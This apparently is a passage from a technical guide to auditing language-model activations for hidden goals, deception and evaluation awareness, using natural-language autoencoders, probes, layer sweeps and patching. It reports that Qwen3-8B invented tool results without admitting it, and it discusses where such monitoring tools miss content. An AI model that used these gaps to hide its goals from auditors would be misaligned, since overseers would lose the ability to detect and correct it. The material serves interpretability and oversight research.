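The denominator is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.739, so the probability of "nowhere" is 0.294 / 0.739, or about 0.40. Silence has raised the probability that the model lacks the goal by only ten points, and the auditor should still think the model more likely than not has it. A mention would have raised the probability that the goal is at the read layer by 52 points.

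Even a perfect reader of that layer, which would eliminate the first row, would leave "nowhere" at only 0.51 after silence, because it is almost equally likely to be silent whether the goal is elsewhere or doesn't exist. Adding a second tool that covered all the other layers, with the same error rates as the original tool, would help about as much. If both tools were silent, "nowhere" would rise to 0.52.

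A mention of the goal is stronger evidence when the tool rarely mentions goals that are absent from its layer. If it mentioned the goal 20% of the time when the goal was absent, a mention would raise the probability that the goal is at the read layer to only 0.67. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the tool reports content that is there and how often it reports content that isn't. If a judge model reads the tool's output for her, both rates have to include the judge's mistakes. Sood's judge, for example, often failed to use a planted word that gave the answer away.

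### Five tests

An auditor can measure those two rates by adding a known concept to a model's activations. A common way is to average the activations on texts about the concept, subtract the average on contrasting texts, and add the resulting vector to the activations of an unrelated text. Bazzani and Mossing made their concept vectors this way and tried several strengths. They added the vectors at layer 12, so a concept that their NLA missed at layer 24 could have faded between the two layers. To measure how well a tool reads layer 24, an auditor should add the vector there. She should also run the tool without the vector to see how often it mentions the concept anyway.

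If the tool misses strongly planted content, its silence is almost no evidence that a concept is absent. If it reports the content, it can detect that concept, although a real goal may be weaker than the planted vector or take a different form. The result also applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The descriptions became more accurate but mentioned injected concepts less often. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A tool trained to avoid false claims may therefore be silent more often.

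Next, she can fit a probe to the activations the tool read, using examples with known answers. If the probe works on new examples, the silence is a readout gap, as in Sood's audit, unless the probe relies on something merely correlated with the content. A failed probe is less conclusive, because she may have had too few examples or the content may not be linearly decodable, like a XOR b at layer 10 in the two-bit example.

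If the probe fails, the researcher should try other layers and tokens. If the content turns up there, the tool had a coverage gap. Bazzani and Mossing found that the best way to search across tokens depends on how long the content lasts. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of activations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to refer to the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging the activations over more tokens made such references more common, until the window became longer than the passage. With secret words, averaging only diluted the signal, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Finding nothing in an average over many tokens is therefore better evidence against a persistent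 motive than against a brief thought.

Once a researcher has found the content the tool left out, she has to change it and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, the tool missed content that affected the output. If it doesn't, the omission may be harmless, or she may have made the change at the wrong layer.

Positive claims also need checking, first against the input. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that many apparent successes of the released Qwen3 oracles are "text inversion", in which the oracle paraphrases text near the activation instead of reading the model's internal state. The auditor could have read that text herself. For an NLA, she can also alter the claim and check whether an independently trained reconstructor's output changes, as in Dingeto's test for private codes.

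| Test | Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant content at the read layer | Tool reports it | Blindness to that concept | The real content is weaker or takes another form |
| Plant content at the read layer | Tool misses it | Nothing about the model | Any explanation of the original silence |
| Fit a probe to the same activations | Probe works | Absence of any usable signal at that layer | The probe uses a correlate |
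| Fit a probe to the same activations | Probe fails | A signal that a probe could easily learn | Non-linear content, or content elsewhere |
| Try other layers and tokens | Content turns up | Absence from the model | The model doesn't use it |
| Try other layers and tokens | Nothing turns up | Content that these readers would reliably detect | Content in a form they can't read |
| Change the content | Output changes | An idle by-product | Other causes contribute |
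| Change the content | Output stays the same | A large effect at that place | An effect at another layer or token |
| Check a positive claim | Claim conflicts with the input | A correct description of the input | The model misread the input |
| Check a positive claim | Only the original reconstructor responds | Reliance on the claim's ordinary meaning alone | The claim happens to be true |

No combination of results proves that a model lacks a goal. But if several tools that read different layers all regularly detect realistic planted content, and none of them finds a goal, that is much stronger evidence that the goal is absent than one untested tool finding nothing.

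### Absent, unrewarded or not yet learned

An auditor who finds a readout gap may wonder whether more training would close it. Bazzani and Mossing give three explanations for content missing from an NLA's text, and the scores during training help distinguish these explanations. They averaged the scores over twelve runs (four versions of the NLA with three random seeds each). Every score rose sharply during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, some kept rising while others levelled off or fell.

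The content may be absent from the activations. The two scores that no change to the NLA had raised, for hint influence and a blogger's age, also stopped improving after the first 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the texts directly, was much worse at guessing the blogger's age than at identifying when a book was written or an author's native language. The clues to age may be weak, which would leave Qwen3-8B with little to represent.

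A tool may leave out content that is present in the activation because its training doesn't reward reporting it. Scores for naming a plausible maths method and for dating a book rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces such content with text more useful for rebuilding the activation, such as repetition of the input.

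The NLA may also not have learned yet to report content that training rewards. Scores for secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of the 500 steps, so more training of the same kind could help.

Falling scores are the most informative of these patterns because they suggest that the NLA could once report the content and then stopped. A flat score is ambiguous because the content may be absent, or training may never have rewarded the NLA for reporting it.

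Other evidence also suggests that matching activations can miss what drives behaviour. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained small modules to edit a model's activations as if a suggestion had been added to the prompt or removed from it. Some modules learned to match the activations the other prompt would have produced, and others learned to match its next-token probabilities. On a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, matching probabilities closed 47.8% of the difference in the model's predictions between the two prompts, while matching activations closed 20.4%. On Gemma-4-E4B, matching activations could increase the difference. These modules are not NLAs, but NLA training also rewards accurate activations rather than accurate predictions.

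### Maths answers without written steps

Researchers have tried several of these tests on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the models about 900 competition maths problems, mostly from US middle schools and the rest from Hungarian high schools, and asked for the answer immediately, so the models had to do any reasoning internally. The NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers (layer 41 in Gemma). Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 then graded each description.

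On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma's NLA did much better when Gemma was right:

| What the description contained | Gemma right (45 problems) | Gemma wrong (78 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's answer, perhaps among others | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma's answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

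Llama's results were similar, and Qwen's were much weaker. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers over the full set, and only two of the descriptions identified a mistake that explained the answer with reasonable confidence.

The NLA's failure to single out the wrong answers could be a coverage gap. A linear probe on Gemma's last layer predicted the first token of the answer about 80% of the time, but a probe on layer 41 did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. Gemma may therefore determine its answer only after layer 41. But the probes had little training data. The NLA also clearly favoured the right answer in 42% of the cases that Gemma got right, so layer 41 probably contains more information about the answer than the probe could find.

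The tool may also miss details because its precision is limited. When the researchers changed only the price in a problem about cans of soup, all three NLAs rebuilt the activations less accurately than a fixed average of the variants would have. An NLA with errors of that size can easily miss an intermediate number.

The positive claims were also hard to confirm. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2^n + 1 and 2^n − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The NLA's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. After the researchers edited this mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference, Gemma answered 6.

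The controls weaken this apparent confirmation. Across 65 problems that seemed suitable for this treatment, a problem's own edit corrected Gemma 11 times, while an edit from a random other problem corrected it 10 times. Disturbing the activation may often be enough to correct the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 also guessed the Carmichael mistake without seeing the NLA's text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the NLA's own description did. The NLA's text may therefore be plausible reasoning made up from a guess at the problem and the answer.

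### Whether activations show that a hint changed the answer

When a hint changes a model's answer, the output of tools that read activations rarely shows the hint's influence. Researchers disagree about whether this information is missing from the activations or the tools fail to show it, and the same tests bear on this question.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader version of the question with a system called CHIVE. It runs a model on real user conversations, looks for unexpected behaviour, and has an agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

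The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every 95% interval included zero. The overall result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus.

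A poor choice of tokens probably doesn't explain this. On short transcripts, Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus the NLA's description of every token at once, and Opus still did no better. The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour. But the NLA's text explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

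The activations may still have contained information despite this result, because the comparison was with Opus, a capable model that had read the transcript. A tool that reported only what Opus could already infer would not have raised the score. Opus models can infer a lot. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour in four of the original NLA case studies to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for possible causes. The models' first three guesses included the cause found with the NLA in at least 60% of attempts at each case.

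Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the cause of a behaviour may depend on the model's weights as well as its activations, that the tools may fail to surface it, or that the agents may need better instructions for using the tools. They say the same kinds of tool do better on model organisms because a secret word or implanted goal stands out when it appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt. Tools may therefore report natural causes less often than their success with planted secrets suggests.

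Another experiment gives indirect evidence that the fact is missing from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own reactions to prompts and each other's. If a model had a usable record of how prompts affected it, it should learn to predict its own reactions better than another model could, but in both cases the other model learned to predict them just as well. This evidence is weak because training may not have taught the models to use such a record.

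Bazzani and Mossing cite the tools' null result as a reason to think that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. In their own hint test, Qwen3-8B saw 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. The NLA read the activation at the last square. Qwen hadn't yet answered at that point and may not have read all the options, so the hint may not have changed its answer yet. The multilayer NLA read more layers but at the same token, so its failure does not rule out a coverage gap.

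Sood's probe, which beat the NLA's text on this question, instead suggests that activations carry some of a hint's influence. Im and colleagues also show this. They asked Gemma-4-E4B and the DeepSeek model whether the person describing a moral dispute was in the wrong, with or without a user remark suggesting that the person was. The remark lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. In samples of 500 responses, a keyword search followed by manual checks found that Gemma acknowledged the remark in 4 and DeepSeek in 113.

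The researchers then kept each response fixed and copied activations between the versions with and without the remark, but only at the final question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks and, for DeepSeek, punctuation. This reproduced 16.2% of the remark's effect on next-token probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, about two to eight times as much as copying activations at the same number of random tokens. An auditor who read only the tokens with obvious meaning could miss this part of the effect. Karvonen and colleagues had ruled out such interventions in their own test because intervening this way comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict.

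A model can carry a hint's influence without representing that the hint changed its answer. Let m be the model's initial preference for option A over option B, and let s be the strength of a hint towards B. The model chooses B when d = m − s is negative. The hint changed the answer only if 0 < m < s.

Suppose every hint has a strength of 2 and the read layer contains only d. If m is 1, then d is −1, and the hint changed the answer. If m is −1, then d is −3, and the model would have chosen B anyway. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn that a value of d between −2 and 0 means the hint changed the answer, and it will always be right. Yet the layer represents only how strongly the model prefers B. A faithful description would report that preference and leave out the change, because the model never compared its answer with the one it would have given without the hint.

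This possible explanation would reconcile Sood's result with the tools' failure. Researchers could test it by training a probe on hints of varying strength. A final preference of −1 could then come from m = 1 and s = 2, where the hint changed the answer, or from m = −0.5 and s = 0.5, where it didn't. If the probe could still tell such cases apart, the layer must contain more than the final preference, and the NLA's silence would be harder to explain.

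## What a probe sweep across layers can and cannot show

When a tool's output omits something and a probe on the same layer also fails to find it, an auditor would naturally try other layers next. Researchers usually do this with a layer sweep, training a separate probe at every layer and comparing the scores. A sweep takes little compute because one run of the model on each text yields the activations for all layers. The scores are easy to misread, though, and some misreadings would lead an auditor to the wrong layer.

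### One probe per layer

The researcher labels a set of texts, for example as tests or ordinary requests, and divides them into a training set and a held-out set. She runs the model on each text and saves the activation at a chosen token from every layer. She then fits a separate probe at each layer, using the same texts, split and token position so that only the layer differs. Finally, she plots accuracy on the held-out set against depth to get the curve.

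Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached probes to each layer of image classifiers and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick applied a related method to BERT, an early language model from Google. They let their probes read a weighted mixture of layers and measured how much each additional layer helped. The layers most useful for identifying parts of speech came first, then those for syntax, and last those for working out which words refer to the same thing. Much of the expectation that abstract content sits deeper in a model comes from results like these.

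### Preferences in Gemma-3-27B

An auditor might care what a model prefers to do. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it choose one from each. They used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, which is higher the more readily the model picks it. They then trained linear probes at 20 of the model's 62 layers to predict the utilities from the activation at the token that closes the user's turn. They measured the correlation r between predicted and actual utilities on tasks the probes had not seen.

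| Layer | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.6 |
| 3 to 25 | rises smoothly |
| 26 to 35 | broad plateau, with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32 |
| 36 to 59 | declines slowly |

At the next token, which names the assistant's role, the peak was 0.835 at layer 29. The best layer differed by three between the two tokens, although their curves were nearly indistinguishable on the plateau. When a plateau is this flat, the position of its peak is weak evidence of where in the model anything happens.

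The curve is still useful for judging a tool. The public NLA for this model reads layer 41, which is a little above the plateau, but preferences should still be easy to decode there. If the NLA's description of the same token leaves out a strong preference, the choice of layer is probably not the reason.

### Finding that a tool reads the wrong layer

A good score on new texts shows that a linear probe can recover the property, or something closely correlated with it, from that layer at the tested token. If probes did well at layer 20 and poorly at layer 53, an auditor would also know that layer 53 was a poor choice for a tool meant to detect the property.

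Single-layer tools for Llama-3.3-70B may miss information that is easier to read at another layer. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates tests from real use. They built a probe from each of six training datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, then kept the best layer for each dataset. The four best probes read layers 23 and 24 and had AUROCs of 0.794 to 0.829. The public SAE and NLA for this model read layers 50 and 53, more than twice as deep. How much they miss depends on how far probe scores have fallen by those layers, and a probe at layer 50 could score almost as high as one at layer 24.

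Nguyen and colleagues cite a score of 0.642 at layer 71 as further evidence that earlier layers represent the distinction more clearly. But that score came from a dataset whose probes did best at layer 71, so they did no better at layers 23 and 24. The low score probably reflects the dataset more than the depth. Comparing layers requires scores from the same dataset at each layer.

### Why scores rise with depth

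A rising curve means that a linear probe can read the information more easily at later layers. By the data-processing inequality, later layers can't have more information about the text than earlier ones when all positions are taken together. In the two-bit example, the bits at layer 10 already determine a XOR b, but a linear probe can read it reliably only at layer 20, after the model has computed it.

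Probe accuracy at a single token may also rise because attention has brought in content from earlier tokens. Repeating the sweep at those tokens helps distinguish this from other causes. If a property is readable at an earlier token from layer 5 and at the last token only from layer 20, the model has probably moved it. If it becomes readable at every token at about layer 20, the model has more likely computed it around that layer.

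Since the residual stream accumulates what layers write, a high score at layer 40 may also be due to something that layer 10 wrote. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to isolate each layer's contribution by training probes on the change it makes:

Δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l

This removes much of what was already in the stream. But a layer can change the stream by erasing something. In the two-bit example, the change between layers 10 and 20 includes −a·v_a, the term that cancels a. A linear probe on this change recovers a perfectly, even though the model has deleted it. A high score therefore shows that the layers wrote something that depends on a. Ordinary probes on the stream before and after are also needed to tell whether the layers added a or removed it.

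### Learning the task instead of reading the model

A probe can score well because it has learned the task from its training examples, with little help from the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they called a control task. For a probe that labels parts of speech, the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed. If "dog" gets label 7, it is 7 in every sentence. Nothing about language connects "dog" to 7, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. They defined

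selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and argued that a good probe should have high selectivity as well as high accuracy.

Their results show that this can change which layer looks best. On ELMo, a language model from before BERT, first-layer probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately than second-layer probes, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. One explanation is that word identity is more accessible in the first layer, which helps a probe memorize. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have picked the first layer with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

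An auditor could adapt the idea to prompts. Suppose a dataset of tests and ordinary requests comes from 30 templates, and each template appears in both the training and test sets. She could give each template a random label and repeat the sweep. If the probes score 95% on the random labels and 97% on the real ones, the 97% is weak evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary requests. A simpler precaution is to keep all prompts from one template in the same set.

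Controls can go wrong too. As a control, Dingeto scored a probe's predictions against the activations of a different document, which should have given chance-level results. The first version paired each example with the next row of the dataset and scored 0.163, above chance, because neighbouring rows were often two positions from the same document and so shared the same facts. Pairing examples half a dataset apart lowered the score to chance.

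### Surface wording

Even a probe that generalizes to new examples may be detecting the words in the prompt. This seems to have affected the sweeps for deception, where two studies found very differently shaped curves. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models and their DeepSeek variants, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of probes on the last token was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way up and then declined slightly. In the Gemma 3 models Kumar tested, by contrast, probes for instructed lies passed an AUROC of 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers and stayed above 0.996 from 30% depth to the top.

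Kumar suspects that the early scores partly reflect the contrasting system prompts. A few layers of attention could carry that difference to the last token. The arguments that Boxo and colleagues collected may have differed less in wording than Kumar's prompts did. If Kumar is right, the prompts also could have affected the later scores, since a probe at layer 30 can use the same cue as a probe at layer 5.

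One way to test for this is to change the words. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* trains probes to recognize abstract rules in examples that use one vocabulary, tests them on examples that use another, then does the reverse and averages the two accuracies:

Acc_l = ½ (Acc_{A→B, l} + Acc_{B→A, l})

A probe that has learned only which words go with which rule should fail this test.

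Another way is to attempt the same task using only the text, without access to the model. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a vector representing its content. Probes trained on Gemma's activations predicted its preferences better. When the researchers left one topic at a time, such as maths or fiction, out of training and tested the Gemma probes on it, r fell only from 0.867 to 0.834.

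The strongest evidence that the probe tracks more than surface wording came from changing the model's preferences. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and wrote the model's compliant answers themselves. Under the default persona, the probe at layer 32 scored the harmless versions higher by 4.52 on average. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful versions higher by 1.15. The text-encoder probe, given the same conversations including the persona prompt, scored the harmless versions higher both times. Its scores could reverse, because a prompt telling the model to lie did reverse them for true and false statements.

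This check supports reading the probe at layer 32 as a measure of preference, but it doesn't cover the correlation of 0.6 at layer 2, which could come largely from topic. Gemma tends to prefer some topics to others, and a few words are often enough to identify a topic. The correlation may therefore reflect topic in the early layers and preference in the middle ones. Only repeating the check at several layers would show where the change happens.

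### Models with random weights

The most drastic baseline is a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at a range of depths in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and in randomized copies of those models. For a sample of 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of when the feature is active. It then read texts with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. Researchers often take high scores on this test as a sign that an SAE has found meaningful features.

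On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Models that had learned nothing produced nearly the same curve that a researcher who plotted only the trained model's scores might have taken as evidence of interpretable features at every depth. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, and earlier work on one-layer models had also found a clear difference.

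Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure that is already in the text. Each word appears rarely and has its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" in a network that has never learned what a Tuesday is. To separate such features from more abstract ones, they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

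Here p_i is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token i, among the texts where the feature is most active. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. It is only a rough guide to abstraction, because a feature for an arbitrary jumble of tokens would also have high entropy.

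The same baseline would be useful for probes. A copy of the model with random weights still receives the words and mixes them through attention, so a sweep on the copy estimates how much a probe can get from the input and the architecture alone. If the two curves coincide in the early layers and separate at layer 15, training has made the property easier to read from layer 15 onward. The baseline doesn't protect against every confound, because a trained model may represent the style or topic of a text much better than a random one, and a probe could use that.

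### High scores from different directions

Two layers can have equally good probes but represent the property differently. Gilg and colleagues checked for this by comparing the weights of their probes. The probe directions from layers 29 to 59 had cosine similarities of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between adjacent layers. The probes from layers 2 to 17 formed a separate, loosely related group, with directions nearly at right angles to those of the later group.

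Comparing weights can be misleading, because probes that point in different directions may still make similar predictions. Suppose an activation has just two independent components, x_1 with a variance of 9 and x_2 with a variance of 1. One probe computes x_1 + x_2 and another computes x_1 − x_2. Their weight vectors are at right angles, yet the correlation between their scores is

(9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8

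because both depend mostly on x_1. Gilg and colleagues met this problem with probes trained under seven different personas at layer 32. The average cosine similarity between the probes was only 0.09, but each one predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity of the preferences themselves could explain.

The more direct test is to run each probe on the activations of every other layer and see how well it predicts. In Gemma, probes from layer 26 upward did almost as well on one another's layers as on their own. Probes from early layers did badly on late layers, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the model has one preference axis that is stable across most of its depth, although the stable part covers only slightly more than half of the layers.

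In Kumar's experiments, probes performed worse when applied to a layer they weren't trained on. On Gemma 3 27B, probes trained on one kind of deception and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.602. Applying the same weights at the layer that suited the new data lowered the average by 0.161. Retraining the probes at that layer regained 0.133, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between the weights and the layer.

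A single layer can also have many directions that predict deception. Boxo and colleagues trained a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated both steps until a new probe did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 on the 14-billion-parameter one. Gilg and colleagues did the same with preferences and found that removing directions hardly affected predictions on familiar topics, but predictions on unfamiliar topics collapsed after the first removal. The remaining directions apparently depended on topic-specific cues. Many of the deception directions could depend on such cues too, so finding nearly 100 of them is weak evidence that the model represents deception in that many ways.

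### Moving an explainer to another layer

Training an explainer for every layer takes a lot of compute, so researchers may instead run an NLA made for one layer on the rest, as the replication on Qwen2.5-7B did. If the NLA then describes layer 5 poorly, the content may be missing from that layer, or the NLA may be unable to read activations unlike those it trained on.

When a tool reads a layer it wasn't trained on, a success is more informative than a failure. Bazzani and Mossing's layer-24 NLA revealed some secret words better from early layers, but if it had found nothing there, the result would have been ambiguous. Fitting a new probe at the early layer would help, because it would be trained on that layer's activations. An explainer trained at several depths, such as the activation oracles, avoids the problem at those depths.

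Another option is to translate the activations first. Dingeto found that probes became less reliable as the model they read continued to train. Fitting a linear map with an offset between the old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases and needed no labels. An auditor could fit a similar map from layer 12 to layer 20 and give its output to a layer-20 NLA. But a map fitted to predict layer 20 would tend to discard anything that layer 20 no longer represents, which is the content a reading of layer 12 should recover.

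### The best of forty layers

Researchers often report the score of the best layer, and this number is too high on average. Suppose a model has 40 layers, none of which contains any trace of the property, and the test set has 200 items, half with each label. Each probe is guessing, so its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.16 standard errors above the mean. The expected accuracy of the best layer is therefore

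0.5 + 2.16 × 0.0354 ≈ 0.576

Even if every probe in a sweep of 40 layers were only guessing, the best layer would have an accuracy of about 57.6%. A single probe would pass the usual 5% significance test at 55.8%. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 passes by luck is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a threshold of about 60.7%.

Scores from different layers aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all the probes are tested on the same items. This reduces the inflation that comes from picking the best layer, but doesn't remove it. The table shows the average score of the best layer when there is no signal.

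| Sweep | Test items | Best layer's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 200 | 50.0% |
| 40 layers that vary like 5 independent ones | 200 | 54.1% |
| 40 independent layers | 200 | 57.6% |
| 40 independent layers | 2,000 | 52.4% |

Choosing the best layer inflates scores most for weak signals and small test sets. Nguyen and colleagues chose their best layers by AUROC on a dataset about the stages of a model's life, and reported the AUROC on that same dataset. Choosing among 80 layers is unlikely to raise a chance-level score to 0.829 unless the dataset is tiny, but it may have raised all six scores somewhat. They compared one of the chosen probes with a random direction at the same layer, which scored 0.517. Comparing it with the best of 80 random directions would have been stricter. They also tested the chosen probes on other datasets, where the earlier selection gives no direct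 advantage.

A researcher can avoid inflating the best layer's score by training the probes on one part of the data, picking the layer on a second part and reporting the score on a third. If there is no signal, the reported score averages 50% however many layers she tried. If she has too little data to split three ways, she can shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole sweep each time and record the best score. The best score with the true labels should exceed nearly all of these. Because each shuffled sweep uses the actual activations, the comparison also accounts for the similarity between layers.

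*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses a version of the first remedy. It divides its prompts into eight groups, holds out one group at a time, and chooses the layer anew for each set of seven training groups. The choice turned out to be unstable:

| Model family | Layers chosen across the eight rounds |
|---|---|
| math-7b | 17 to 19 in seven rounds, 27 in one |
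| llama-8b | 12 to 23 |
| qwen-14b | 27 to 45 |
| qwen-32b | 43 in six rounds, 29 and 47 in the others |

A score obtained this way is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, but it doesn't identify a layer where the content is. For qwen-14b, leaving out a different eighth of the prompts could move the best layer by 18 layers. The paper also repeats its analysis with one fixed layer per family, the median of the layers chosen before. This is a sensible check, though the median depends on all eight groups of prompts and so isn't completely independent of the test data.

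Separate data may still lead to a poor choice of layer if it is too easy. Kumar's probe for Gemma 3 27B read layer 27 and dropped to chance on eight unfamiliar styles. In a later experiment, a probe at layer 34 trained without any of those styles averaged about 0.92 on them. Both layers had near-perfect scores on plain answers, so those answers couldn't have shown which layer to prefer. Most of the recovery Kumar obtained with more varied training data may also have come before that data was added, since adding it raised the layer 34 score on the four styles left out of training from 0.921 to 0.983.

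Kumar attributes the difference between the two experiments to the change of layer. But the 4B model's average also rose, from 0.759 to 0.91, and Kumar reports a new layer only for the 27B model, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. Either way, an auditor who expects unusual text should include some in the data she uses to choose a layer.

### What a flat curve leaves open

When no layer scores much above chance, the content may be absent, or it may sit at a token the sweep didn't read. Averaging over positions raised the chance-corrected accuracy of Dingeto's probes for a text's general subject from about 18% to as much as 50%. A sweep at one token would have missed much of what the model represented about the subject.

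A linear probe can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Kumar trained small neural networks alongside the linear probes and found that they performed almost no better, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. This is weaker evidence against nonlinear codes than it appears, because the linear probes left almost no room for improvement. The comparison would be more informative for a property that linear probes fail to detect.

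Finally, the content may lie in a relation between layers. Suppose a model favors answer A or B at layer 10, and by layer 30 has either kept that answer or switched. If it switches half the time, whichever answer it favored first, a probe at layer 10 can't predict the switch. A probe at layer 30 can't detect it either if only the final answer remains there. A probe that received both layers could detect the switch by comparing them, but only if the probe was nonlinear.

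Dingeto's probes for the specific facts in a text stayed at about 6% chance-corrected accuracy from layer 16 to layer 27 and at every position tested, but a second method of reading the activations showed what they missed. For this comparison, Dingeto took 316 false claims from the NLA's descriptions for which the true value was a single token. At several layers, Dingeto counted how often each of two methods ranked the true value among the top 50 tokens in the vocabulary. One method was a trained linear probe. The other was the model's output head, which normally turns the last activation into scores for the next token, applied here to the activations of lower layers.

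| Layer | Output head | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| 21 (read by the NLA) | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 24 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 26 | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 27 | 10.1% | 6.0% |

Layer numbers here count the layers completed, out of 28, so layer 21 is layer 20 in the NLA's own numbering. The output head found 2 of the 316 values at the NLA's layer and about 32 at layer 27. The trained probe's results, by contrast, barely change with depth, so on their own they would suggest that late layers are no better than early ones.

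The output head has an advantage in the last layers because the model learned to put its predictions into a form this head can read. Some missed values may therefore have become visible because the model was about to write them, not because it had kept a better record of the earlier text. The practical gain for an auditor is small. Even at layer 27, about 90% of the missed values were outside the output head's top 50, so moving the NLA to a later layer would probably have corrected few of its false claims.

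## Whether the layer where content is readable is the layer where it acts

Dingeto's output head recovered more of the missed facts at layer 27 than at the layer the NLA reads, but that doesn't show that the model uses those facts at layer 27. Probes have the same limit, because they may recover content that the model finished using ten layers earlier. To find out whether the output depends on the content at a layer, a researcher has to change the activation there and check whether the output changes.

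### Patching and steering at every layer

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". The researcher runs the Oakland prompt and saves the activation at one token and one layer. She then runs the Dallas prompt up to that layer, overwrites the activation at the matching token with the saved one, and lets the model compute the remaining layers as usual. The size of the effect is

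E_l = (p_patched − p_Dallas) / (p_Oakland − p_Dallas)

where each p is the probability of "Sacramento" in that run. E_l is 0 if the patch changed nothing, and 1 if "Sacramento" became as likely as in the Oakland run. Repeating this at each layer gives a patching sweep. It takes far more compute than a probe sweep, because every patch needs its own run. Covering 20 tokens at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B would take 1,600 runs for one pair of prompts.

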